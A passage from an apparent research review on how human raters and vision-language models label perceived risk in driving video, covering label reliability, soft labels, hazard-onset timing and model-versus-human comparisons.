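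Average risk alone didn't determine which video students chose as the most dangerous. Two videos averaged 3.14 and 3.11, but 11 students chose the first and 22 chose the second. A few frightening seconds may have counted for more than the rest of the lap, as duration neglect would predict, but seven videos that differed in many ways aren't enough to establish this. A direct test would show people versions of the same event that have equal peak risk and differ only in how long the danger lasts. Some people would rate the risk continuously, and others would give a single score.

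## Risk labels in machine-learning datasets

Developers often need labels for thousands of traffic scenes, and few can pay 2,000 people to rate them. They usually hire a small panel of annotators and use the panel's labels both to train a model and to evaluate it. The meaning of these labels varies a great deal.

*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) introduced RAID, a Honda dataset of 4,691 video clips from the San Francisco Bay Area. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for vision-language models (AI models that take images with text and answer in text), built from 1,295 still pictures. Two studies at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used video from nuPlan, a public driving dataset. In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (Huang, Yang and Hu, 2025), 20 people rated 113 clips. In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction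 Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (Yang, Huang and Hu, 2025), 42 people rated about 24 minutes of footage, and 40 gave valid data.

| | RAID | Drive-P2D | nuPlan, 20 raters | nuPlan, 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark what made the car stop or deviate | Grade a picture from 1 to 5 by a written rule | Hold down a key from 1 to 5 while the video plays | Press a key from 0 to 4 while the video plays |
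| People per scene | 2, then a reviewing expert | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Agreement statistic | ICC of 0.87 | None given for the grades | Only the share who agreed at each moment | None |
| Disagreement | The expert decides | The grades are averaged | Contested moments lose their label | Four groups of people get separate models |
| Model's output | Whether the car carries on, and which object matters | Answers to questions about the picture | Risk level | Risk level |

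### Labels based on what the car did

RAID's annotators had at least five years of driving experience. They imagined themselves as the driver and looked for situations that made the car stop or leave its path. They drew a box around the object most responsible and assigned that object to one of ten classes, such as a jaywalker, a car cutting in or a stop sign. They also marked when the car continued undisturbed and when it changed its motion.

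This approach defines risk as influence on the driver. A red light that makes a driver stop is labelled a "risk object", even if the driver feels no danger. If a driver fails to notice a cyclist and carries on, the encounter gets no risk label. The Swedish observers in Malmö graded conflicts by when somebody braked or swerved, so they could also miss encounters in which nobody reacted.

Agarwal and colleagues don't say which labels their ICC of 0.87 describes. An ICC is meant for numbers, and most of RAID's labels are categories, so they may have calculated it from the positions of the boxes or from the start and end times of situations. If it came from box positions, 0.87 could mean that the two annotators chose the same object in about 87% of clips and unrelated objects in the rest. If it came from times, high agreement would be unsurprising, because the video displayed the car's speed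 and both annotators could see when the car stopped.

RAID has no grades of danger, so its agreement figure, whichever labels it covers, is little evidence of how well people agree on degrees of danger. Experts seem to agree less when they have to give a grade. In *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), two experts watched 50 videos in which an AI system had highlighted risky pedestrians. They graded the system's warnings on a seven-point scale from far too cautious to far too bold, with an ICC of 0.61. If 0.61 is the reliability of their average grade, the reliability of one expert's grades was only about 0.44. The comparison with RAID is loose because these experts judged warnings, not the scenes themselves.

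An example scene in *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) shows the same difference. Both raters noted a stop sign, but one described the traffic as light and the other as moderate.

A system that highlights whatever the driver should be watching needs to identify the dangerous object but doesn't need to rate the danger. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the car would continue or alter its motion. To find the object responsible, they removed road users from the model's input one at a time and chose the one whose removal made the model most confident that the car would continue. They used the annotators' boxes only to check these choices. The best version had an accuracy of 22%, compared with 7% for choosing objects at random. These figures are low partly because they are averaged over ten standards for how closely the boxes must overlap,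 some of them very strict.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a risk score for each pedestrian, and the score falls if the pedestrian seems to be looking at the car. The score has two parts, which they weighted equally, though they conceded that this may be wrong. They illustrated the scores with a few examples, but to check them properly they would need people to grade the danger.

### A written rule for grading danger

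Tang and colleagues define risk as the short-term likelihood of a collision and the potential severity of its consequences, assuming a reasonable driver. Their written rule describes each of five grades. A 3 means a conflict may arise soon but should be resolved safely if the driver responds in time. A 4 means an unsafe outcome is likely unless the driver acts immediately. A 5 means a collision is very likely, for example because a pedestrian has suddenly appeared at close range.

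These descriptions differ in how likely a collision is and how urgently the driver must act. They leave out how much harm the collision would do, even though the definition includes it. Annotators who follow the rule closely could therefore give the same grade to a likely scrape in a car park and a likely head-on crash.

A picture counts as high-risk if its two grades average at least 4, so a 3 and a 5 qualify but a 3 and a 4 do not. Tang and colleagues had a third person settle disagreements about the answers to the test questions, but not about risk. Some of the pictures come from KITTI, which is also the source of the 210 German pictures. For those 210, the average of two untrained raters had a reliability of only about 0.23. A written rule and more varied pictures should make reliability higher here, but without an agreement statistic we cannot tell how much higher.

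Errors in the grades have limited consequences, because the grades only sort the pictures and no model has to predict them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 65% on all the questions and 72% on those about high-risk pictures. Sorting errors would make such differences look smaller than they are. The grading rule also assigns a 4 to scenes in which the driver should brake or yield at once, so the best action in high-risk pictures will often be to slow down. A model with a general bias towards caution could therefore do well on them.

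### Dropping the moments people disagreed about

Huang and colleagues told participants to rate risk by intuition and as quickly as possible. The video played only while the participant held down a key, from 1 for no risk to 5 for high risk. The researchers regarded much of the disagreement between participants as noise, and kept the label for a moment (about one second of video) only if enough people had chosen the same level. They merged levels 4 and 5 because people rarely used them. The table is calculated from their published counts.

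| Level | Moments | Agreement required | Moments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 1,403 | 90% | 661 (47%) |
| Almost no risk | 2,013 | 75% | 52 (3%) |
| Slight risk | 915 | 65% | 47 (5%) |
| Risk or high risk | 115 | 60% | 15 (13%) |

Overall, 17% of the moments kept their labels, and 85% of those were labelled as no risk. Only 114 of the 3,043 moments at higher risk levels kept theirs. The 20 participants therefore agreed well on which moments carried no risk, but seldom on how risky the others were.

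Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on the moments people had agreed about, then used it to label the disputed ones. They added its most confident predictions to the training data, repeated the process several times and discarded the remaining moments. Many of the final training labels may therefore be the network's predictions for moments people disagreed about.

Reported accuracy rose from 67.79% to 87.91% with this strategy. But the first figure is for the full test set and the second is for the agreed moments only, so some of the improvement must come from an easier test. The agreed test set contained 34 real moments above "no risk", including six at the top level. To balance the levels, the researchers added artificial examples resembling the real ones until each level had 184 examples. About 70% of the test examples were therefore artificial, including 178 of the 184 at the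 top level.

The network's score of 67.79% is also hard to judge without knowing how often another 20 people would have given the same labels. If they would have matched only 70% of the labels, the network was close to the best possible score, but if they would have matched 95%, it was making many real mistakes. Huang and colleagues could estimate this by splitting their participants into two groups and checking how often the groups' most common ratings matched, though groups of ten would match somewhat less often than groups of 20.

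### Separate models for different people

Yang and colleagues treated some of the disagreement as real differences between people. They sorted their 40 participants into four groups by gender, age, driving experience and driving style, and trained a separate network for each group. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.895 for a single network to an average of 0.949 for the four.

This may mean that people with similar traits perceive risk similarly, but groups formed at random might have given the same result. In a group of only ten people, the most common rating at any moment tends to cover a larger share of the answers by chance, and a network can learn these chance patterns if its training and test moments come from the same footage. Training networks on random groups of the same sizes would show how much the traits matter. They may not matter much, since age and gender hardly affected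 the average ratings of De Winter and colleagues' participants.

### Are small panels good enough?

De Winter and colleagues criticise the four earlier studies with 8 to 14 raters for treating risk rating as an ordinary labelling task, like marking the cars in a picture. They argue that using so few raters, or asking them only once, may make models less accurate.

One of the four, *Risky Action Recognition in Lane Change Video Clips using Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2019), shows how this could happen. Yurtsever and colleagues had ten annotators score 860 clips from 1 to 5. They normalised each annotator's scores, which removes differences in leniency, and averaged the results for each clip. They labelled the top 5% (43 clips) risky and the other 817 safe.

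Suppose one annotator's reliability was 0.2, so the average of ten had a reliability of 0.71. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 24 of the 43 "risky" clips would belong in the true top 5%. Even if the average had a reliability of 0.9, only about 32 would. A cut-off near the end of the scale therefore produces many wrong labels, even when the averages look fairly reliable. The cut-off is also relative, so 43 clips would have counted as risky even if every driver had changed lanes safely.

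One reasonable reply to de Winter and colleagues is that their figures come from untrained people rating ordinary driving, and that a panel with training, clear rules and more varied scenes should agree better. *Safety4DM* (2026), for instance, describes RoadRisk, a dataset of 6,000 pictures to which professional annotators assigned risk levels using written definitions. The pictures include floods, snow and obstacles, and are strictly balanced across risk levels. But high reliability on such a varied set wouldn't carry over to everyday traffic.

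Training helps less when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), five annotators labelled features such as the gender of pedestrians. They had been trained on how certain they needed to be, but when a pedestrian's face and hair were hidden, three assigned a gender and two said it was unclear. According to the paper, a firm criterion is very difficult to establish. A criterion for danger is probably even harder to establish, and the Malmö observers often disagreed despite their training.

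Another reply is that noisy labels do less harm in training than in testing. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 ratings. A model's errors in learning how much a feature such as distance matters have a variance roughly proportional to

$$\frac{u + e/k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of scenes, $k$ is the number of raters per scene, $e$ is the variance from disagreement and noise, and $u$ is the variance between scenes that the model's features can't explain. With $e$ = 4 and $u$ = 0.5, rating 1,000 scenes ten times each gives 0.0009. Rating 10,000 scenes once each gives 0.00045. For the same money, the model learns more from many scenes with one unreliable rating each.

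However, this works only if different scenes get different raters. If the same two people label everything and both dislike lorries, their dislike won't average out however many scenes they rate, and the model will learn it. The test set also needs reliable labels, because noise there limits the score even a perfect model can reach. A developer could therefore use many scenes and raters for training, with only a few ratings per scene, and have a larger group rate each test scene.

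### How a shared rule affects every label

A clear rule makes annotators agree, but any error in the rule then affects all of their labels without lowering their agreement.

In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of whether AI models warn of accidents in time, annotators marked the frame where each risk began. When the first sign was ambiguous, they were told to err on the late side, because an early mark would penalise reasonable warnings. This is sensible, but it biases the ambiguous labels towards later times, and agreement between annotators would not reveal that bias. If every annotator marked the start half a second late, they would agree perfectly, even though a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

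Yang and colleagues reminded participants to consider risk factors such as vehicles' distance and speed. Their network then predicted the ratings mainly from the positions and motion of the cars and pedestrians. It may have performed well partly because the researchers had told participants to judge risk by some of the same information. Without the reminder, participants might have given more weight to fog or a child by the road.

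A labelling rule in RAID seems to have made a model less accurate for cars blocking the lane. Annotators labelled the driver's action by the intended route, so a car that swerved around a blockage was still labelled "going straight". When Agarwal and colleagues added these labels to the model's training, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy for cars blocking the lane fell from 34% to 12%. They suspect that the swerves looked like turns, so the labels contradicted the model's input.

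Developers can also label risk without human raters. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) describes K-Risk, a collection of 31,398 events. Its risk levels come from thresholds for time to collision, hard braking and sudden lane changes, and from the driver risk field. Applying the thresholds to the same data always gives the same labels, so their reliability is perfect. But the driver risk field is a model of perceived risk, and if K-Risk's version keeps the field's weakness at junctions, the labels will have it too.

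### Averages and individual opinions

If ten people rate a scene 1 for risk and another ten rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a scene that everybody rated 3. A model trained on averages would predict moderate danger for both scenes, although in the first, half of the passengers would be calm and half alarmed.

De Winter and colleagues acknowledge the argument that perceived risk is personal and that models should predict it for each individual. They answer that one person's ratings are too unreliable to serve as a reference, citing the average correlation of 0.41 between one person's ratings and the crowd's. But that correlation measures how typical a person's ratings are, not their stability.

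The invented example at the beginning had a scene variance of 1 and a variance of 4 from disagreement and noise, so one rating had a reliability of 1/5 = 0.2 as a measure of the group's opinion. If lasting personal disagreement and noise each account for half of the 4, the same rating has a reliability of (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6 as a measure of that person's own opinion. Separating disagreement from noise requires the same person to rate the same scene more than once, and none of the four projects in the first table reports collecting such ratings.

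### Training on the spread of ratings

Instead of the average, a model can predict what share of people would choose each rating. Machine-learning researchers call such shares soft labels. If $q_r$ is the share of raters who chose rating $r$ and $p_r$ is the share the model predicts, the usual measure of error is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_r q_r \log p_r$$

Cross-entropy loss is smallest when the predicted shares of each rating equal the real ones. For a scene with ten ratings of 1 and ten of 5, a prediction of half 1s and half 5s has a loss of 0.69. A prediction of 90% 1s and 10% 5s has a loss of 1.20, and a confident prediction of 3 has a much larger loss. If error were measured as the squared distance from the average rating, a prediction of 3 would have zero error, because 3 is the average.

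*PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a driving dataset that makes this possible, although it is about pedestrians' intentions rather than danger. It contains 196 encounters in which a car and a pedestrian would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction. Between 9 and 24 people watched each video and recorded, frame by frame, whether they thought the pedestrian would cross in front of the car, thought the pedestrian would not cross, or were not sure. The dataset includes every viewer's answers.

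In 58% of the scenes, fewer than 20% of people on average disagreed with the most common answer. But in more than 30% of the scenes, no answer had a majority at some point. People also changed their minds at different times. A single consensus label per video would have hidden both the disagreement and the differences in timing.

Jing and colleagues used the disagreement to give uncertain cases less weight in training, but the models still had to predict a single answer for each case. The weighting raised their model's accuracy from 60.30% to 61.67% and improved three other models by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. These are small gains on a test set of about 39 videos.

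Averaging viewers' answers is simpler but loses some of the information. PIE, an earlier dataset, also asked viewers whether pedestrians meant to cross, and averaged their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) divides these averages into three equal ranges: no intention, unsure and intention. An average of 0.5 becomes "unsure" whether every viewer was uncertain or half were sure the pedestrian meant to cross and half were sure of the opposite. A car should perhaps be careful in both cases, but the scene looked unclear to everyone only in the first.

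Predicting the spread of ratings still requires many raters per scene. If half of all people would call a scene dangerous, the share in a group of ten typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points, and two annotators can't show much of a spread. The shares also include careless answers, so a model trained on them will learn to predict some carelessness along with the real differences between people.

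## Vision-language models compared with human raters

A substitute for human raters could make large numbers of ratings affordable. In late 2023, Driessen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on the 210 German pictures from de Winter and colleagues' study and compared its scores with the crowd's average scores.

### GPT-4V's scores for the 210 pictures

GPT-4V's risk scores agreed poorly with human ratings when it received one picture at a time. Driessen and colleagues submitted each picture 211 times and asked for a risk score from 0 to 100. The answer was 20 in 73.7% of cases. GPT-4V's average scores for the pictures correlated with the crowd's at 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for a typical member of the crowd. More repetition would hardly have helped, because most of the answers were identical.

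The results improved when each prompt contained four random pictures. GPT-4V gave a score of 20 only 17.9% of the time, presumably because it could compare the pictures with one another. The researchers standardised the four scores from each prompt to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each picture's scores over many random batches. Shuffling the pictures also helped, since the first one in a batch often got the lowest score.

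They then ran 24 prompts, on topics such as risk, stress and visibility, 1,000 times each. They combined the results into one score per picture using factor analysis, which finds what a set of answers has in common. This score correlated with the crowd's averages at 0.78. Single-rater reliability for these pictures is about 0.13, so the score is about as good as the average of ten human raters.

Some of the improvement may come from using more answers. The combined score used about 440 answers per picture, twice as many as the longest run of a single prompt. But the correlation for that prompt was already levelling off, so varying the questions probably helped too.

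Adding the number of people in view, the size of the detected objects and the car's speed raised the correlation to 0.83, compared with 0.75 for those three measures alone. Like de Winter and colleagues, they did not test their equation on new pictures. Their equation leaves about 31% of the variation in the crowd's averages unexplained, compared with 44% for the earlier one.

Scoring in batches is poorly suited to a car, which encounters one scene at a time. Standardising scores within each batch also removes the overall level of danger, so four near-crashes get the same average as four empty roads. The method can therefore rank scenes, but it can't support a rule such as "slow down above 50%". A developer could perhaps get around this by adding three reference pictures with known ratings to every prompt.

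Nor was GPT-4V cheaper than people. The longest run cost $287 for about 46,000 scores, or 0.6 cents each, while de Winter and colleagues paid 25 cents for 100 ratings. (That was very low pay, and models have changed a great deal since 2023.)

### Why questions about comfort worked as well as questions about risk

GPT-4V's answers about how a driver would feel matched the crowd's risk ratings slightly better than its answers about risk did.

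| What the prompt asked about | Correlation with the crowd's risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's driving skills | −0.76 |
| Comfort (same prompt run twice) | −0.75 and −0.74 |
| Agitation | 0.74 |
| Stress (same prompt run twice) | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| Difficulty | 0.73 |
| Risk (two wordings) | 0.70 and 0.67 |
| Probability of a collision | 0.69 |
| Risk, with 100 meaning no risk | −0.63 |
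| Visibility | 0.54 |
| Traffic density | 0.42 |
| Risk to pedestrians | 0.13 |

The correlations for comfort and confidence are negative because people feel less comfortable and confident in riskier scenes.

Driessen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different meanings of "risk" combined in the crowd's averages. They suggest that confidence, stress or comfort may be somewhat closer to what drivers judge when asked about risk. This would fit Fuller's finding that felt risk rises with difficulty.

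However, only GPT-4V answered all these questions, so the results are weak evidence about people. GPT-4V may have given much the same answer to each question. The prompts about confidence, stress, difficulty and risk (in its first wording) all had absolute correlations of at least 0.92 with the common factor. A model that ranked the pictures from calm to demanding and reused that ranking for every question would produce the same table without distinguishing comfort from danger. To find out whether people distinguish them, researchers would need to ask people about both comfort and danger in the same pictures.

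The confidence prompt's small advantage is probably more than random variation in GPT-4V's answers. Running the same wording twice changed the correlation by about 0.01, while the correlations for the confidence and risk prompts differed by 0.06. The advantage could still be specific to these 210 pictures.

Prompts can also change how a model uses a scale. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o labelled about 200 dashcam pictures that two experienced drivers had also labelled. With no examples in the prompt, it agreed with the drivers about visibility at intersections 21.7% of the time, less than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three categories. When the prompt described all three categories, agreement rose to 57.0%. GPT-4o's boundaries between the categories had probably differed from the drivers'.

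No model could have scored 100%, because the study compared the model's labels with each driver's separately and the two drivers sometimes disagreed. If they agreed on 70% of pictures, for example, the highest possible score would be 85%, because the model's label for each remaining picture could match at most one driver's.

### Six newer models and three people watching the same five seconds

Still pictures can't show whether a model detects danger as it develops. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, tested this on real dashcam and everyday video with six models from 2026. Each test item was a five-second window of 31 frames. At the last frame, the models had to rate the risk from 0 (none) to 4 (critical) and decide whether to issue a warning.

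Three people answered the same questions about 820 windows from 180 clips. Of these clips, 120 were dashcam accidents from the MM-AU dataset, 30 were hazards from *PaSBench-Video*, and 30 contained no hazard. The raters never saw the accident itself, and they could replay a window but could not change an answer after seeing a later window from the same clip.

Pairs of raters agreed on whether to warn in 81.9% of windows (Fleiss' kappa 0.63). They gave the same risk level in 58.7%, but most disagreements must have been small, because Krippendorff's alpha for the levels was 0.75. If we treat that alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of all three has a reliability of about 0.9. It took about 60 raters to reach that figure for the German pictures. Much of the difference probably comes from the scenes, which here range from uneventful footage to the last half-second before a crash.

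Vasileva then measured how well people and models detected hazard onset. Each hazard clip has an official onset time from its dataset. A rater scores 1 for a clip if their risk rating half a second after the onset is higher than their rating one second before it, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0 if it is lower. The onset score is the average over clips, so a rater whose ratings ignored the hazard would score about 0.5.

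The three people scored 0.76, 0.68 and 0.77, with an average of 0.73. When Vasileva averaged their risk ratings before calculating the score, it rose to 0.82, partly because averaging breaks ties. For example, if one rater's rating rises from 1 to 2 at the onset while the other two stay at 1, their separate scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. But their mean rating has risen, so the pooled score is 1.

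All six models scored below the individual average, by 0.06 to 0.18 before rounding. The table's first two numeric columns cover the 150 hazard clips that people rated, and the last covers all 666 in the study.

| | Onset score | Average risk level 0.5 s before the accident | Clips with no warning before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 2.64 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 2.13 | 15% |
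| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 2.45 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 3% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 1.70 | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 2.01 | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 0.65 | 52% |

Low onset scores had different causes across models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash already gave high ratings before the onset, so their ratings had less room to rise. One second before the onset, Opus warned in 57% of clips and people did in 25%. Nemotron scored low because it seldom warned at all.

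These differences make it hard to use a model as a substitute rater, even after correcting for leniency. On average, Opus rated the risk 1.15 levels higher than people did one second before the onset, but almost the same as people just before the accident. Subtracting 1.15 from all its ratings would remove the first difference but put its ratings just before the accident about one level below people's.

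The models also varied in consistency. When Vasileva gave them the same windows again, the kappa between their first and second decisions ranged from 0.51 for Nemotron to 0.93 for GPT-6 Astra. The three people did not repeat any windows, so the study can't show whether the models were more consistent than people.

The comparison may understate what the models can do, since each received only one prompt and no worked examples. In the GPT-4o study, examples improved agreement with people considerably. Reducing the number of frames from 31 to 11 made little difference for three of the models, which made the same decision in 86% to 95% of a small sample of windows.

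### When a hazard begins

People often saw danger before the official onset. In 35 of the 120 MM-AU clips (29%), at least two of the three raters warned before it. The raters answered only at 2.5 seconds and 1 second before the onset, so the study can't show exactly when they would first have warned.

People also sometimes warn when nothing is going to happen. A majority of raters warned at one of the two earliest moments in 3 of the 30 hazard-free clips (10%). That leaves a difference of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 5 to 32). The result also depends on how many raters have to agree.

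| Raters who warned at the same early moment | MM-AU accident clips | Hazard-free clips |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 52% | 20% |
| At least two | 29% | 10% |
| All three | 14% | 7% |

If all three raters have to warn, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The 10% baseline may also be too low for dashcam video. The hazard-free clips came from *PaSBench-Video*, where more than half of such clips show homes or surveillance scenes instead of driving, and ordinary driving may prompt more warnings than those scenes do. Nobody asked the raters for their reasons, so some early warnings may have been about something other than the eventual accident.

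Even so, there is other evidence that some MM-AU timestamps are late. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, gives an example in which the abnormal behaviour is already obvious in frame 37 but the official start is frame 44, a delay of about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second.

Datasets also define the onset differently:

- *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024), which introduced MM-AU, averaged the times that five volunteers marked as the beginning of the accident.
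- *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) combined several annotators' judgements of the earliest moment when a focused person could recognise that danger was coming.
- *BADAS* (2025) asked ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates when they would start to act, and took the median.

The start of a hazard, the moment a driver notices it and the moment the driver brakes are different events. A car may start to drift out of its lane a moment before a watchful driver notices, and the driver may wait another half-second before braking. In *BADAS*, the median alert time was 1.70 seconds before the collision, and 90% of the times fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. Much of this range presumably reflects how quickly each accident developed. But the paper suggests that alerts more than 3.47 seconds ahead were probably responses to normal variations in traffic. A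 few could have come from people who saw real danger early.

Knowing the outcome can affect the timestamp as well. Annotators who have seen the crash know which car to watch, so they may mark the danger earlier than somebody watching live. Vasileva's raters often warned earlier than the MM-AU timestamp even though they didn't know what would happen, probably because MM-AU marks when something abnormal begins, whereas people may already be worried about a small gap or a scooter near the car's path.

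A late timestamp matters when a test counts every earlier warning as a mistake, as *PaSBench-Video* did with 13 models in May 2026. In the driving clips, 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warnings and 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's counted as too early. Some of those warnings may have been reasonable, especially since the annotators marked ambiguous onsets late. But late timestamps can't explain most of the problem, at least for Opus 4.7, which also warned in 82% of the driving clips without a hazard.

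### Erasing the other road user

A model can warn at the right time because it is responding to something other than the hazard, such as a busy junction. To test this, Vasileva used a generative AI video editor to erase the road user who caused the accident from 207 dashcam clips and, for comparison, to change that road user's colour in another copy of each clip. Both copies had editing marks, but only the recoloured copy still contained the hazard.

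Half a second before the accident, erasing the road user lowered the warning rates of all six models, from a drop of 16 percentage points for Nemotron to 62 for GPT-6 Astra. Changing the colour had little effect on its own. One second before the official onset, erasing the road user lowered the warning rates by only 4 to 19 points.

Two people checked 100 of the edited clips and found that the road user was gone in 81. In those 81, the drop was larger, at 17 to 77 points. In the other 19, where the road user was still visible or had been replaced, there was no clear drop. This suggests that the models' decisions changed because the road user was missing, not because the clips had been edited.

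Another person, who had not seen the originals, rated the 100 edited clips and warned in 13 of the 19 failed edits but only 6 of the 81 successful ones. Four of those six warnings were about the camera car itself. A scene can still look unsafe after a hazard is erased. In one clip, the editor had removed the car ahead but not the driver's swerve to avoid it, so the driver seemed to lose control for no reason.

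GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each warned in 10 of the 81 successful edits. Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 25, and the observer agreed with only three of those warnings. GLM-5.3-Flash warned in 31, and the observer agreed with only two. Many of the warnings from these last two models seem to have been responses to traffic in general.

The test shows that most warnings depended on the road user's presence, but not why. The models may have recognised a collision course, or a large vehicle close to the camera may have triggered a warning wherever it was heading. Erasing a harmless road user of similar size would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the edited versions was designed to do that.

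The models' explanations of their warnings suggest that they sometimes misidentify the danger. In *PaSBench-Video*, an average of only 57% of each model's correctly timed first warnings also identified the right source of danger. A common error was identifying the wrong vehicle.

### Which human standard is fair?

Whether the best models match people depends on whether they are compared with individual raters or with the pooled ratings. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had about the same onset score as the weakest of the three raters, but trailed each of the other two by 0.08 to 0.10. All six models trailed the pooled ratings by 0.15 to 0.27.

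The average individual score is the fairest comparison for a single model answer, because both include the inconsistencies of a single judgement. The pooled score is a better target for a system that can combine several answers, but for a fair comparison a researcher would also pool the model's ratings. Repeating the same prompt might not help GPT-6 Astra much, since its warning decisions hardly varied, but using different prompts might help, as it seems to have helped GPT-4V.

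A third possible standard is the actual outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But every hazard clip in the study ended in an accident, so a model that always warned would get all of them right. In ordinary traffic, by contrast, most dangerous moments end safely. Only two of the 973 events that observers recorded in Malmö were collisions. If outcome were the only standard, a warning about any of the other 971 would count as a false alarm, even if someone had braked hard to avoid a crash.

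Three raters are also too few to represent people in general. Vasileva calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the clips, so they account for variation between videos but not between raters. A rough calculation from the three individual scores gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.86 for the average person. The smallest gap between people and a model (0.06) is well within that uncertainty, but the largest (0.18) is probably real.

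The raters were unpaid adult volunteers, and the study collected no demographic data, so their driving experience is unclear. Experience may matter less for risk ratings than for the decision to warn, which also depends on how much a person minds false alarms. With a few dozen raters, researchers could estimate how much people differ in their ratings and in their decisions to warn, and see where a model falls within the human range.
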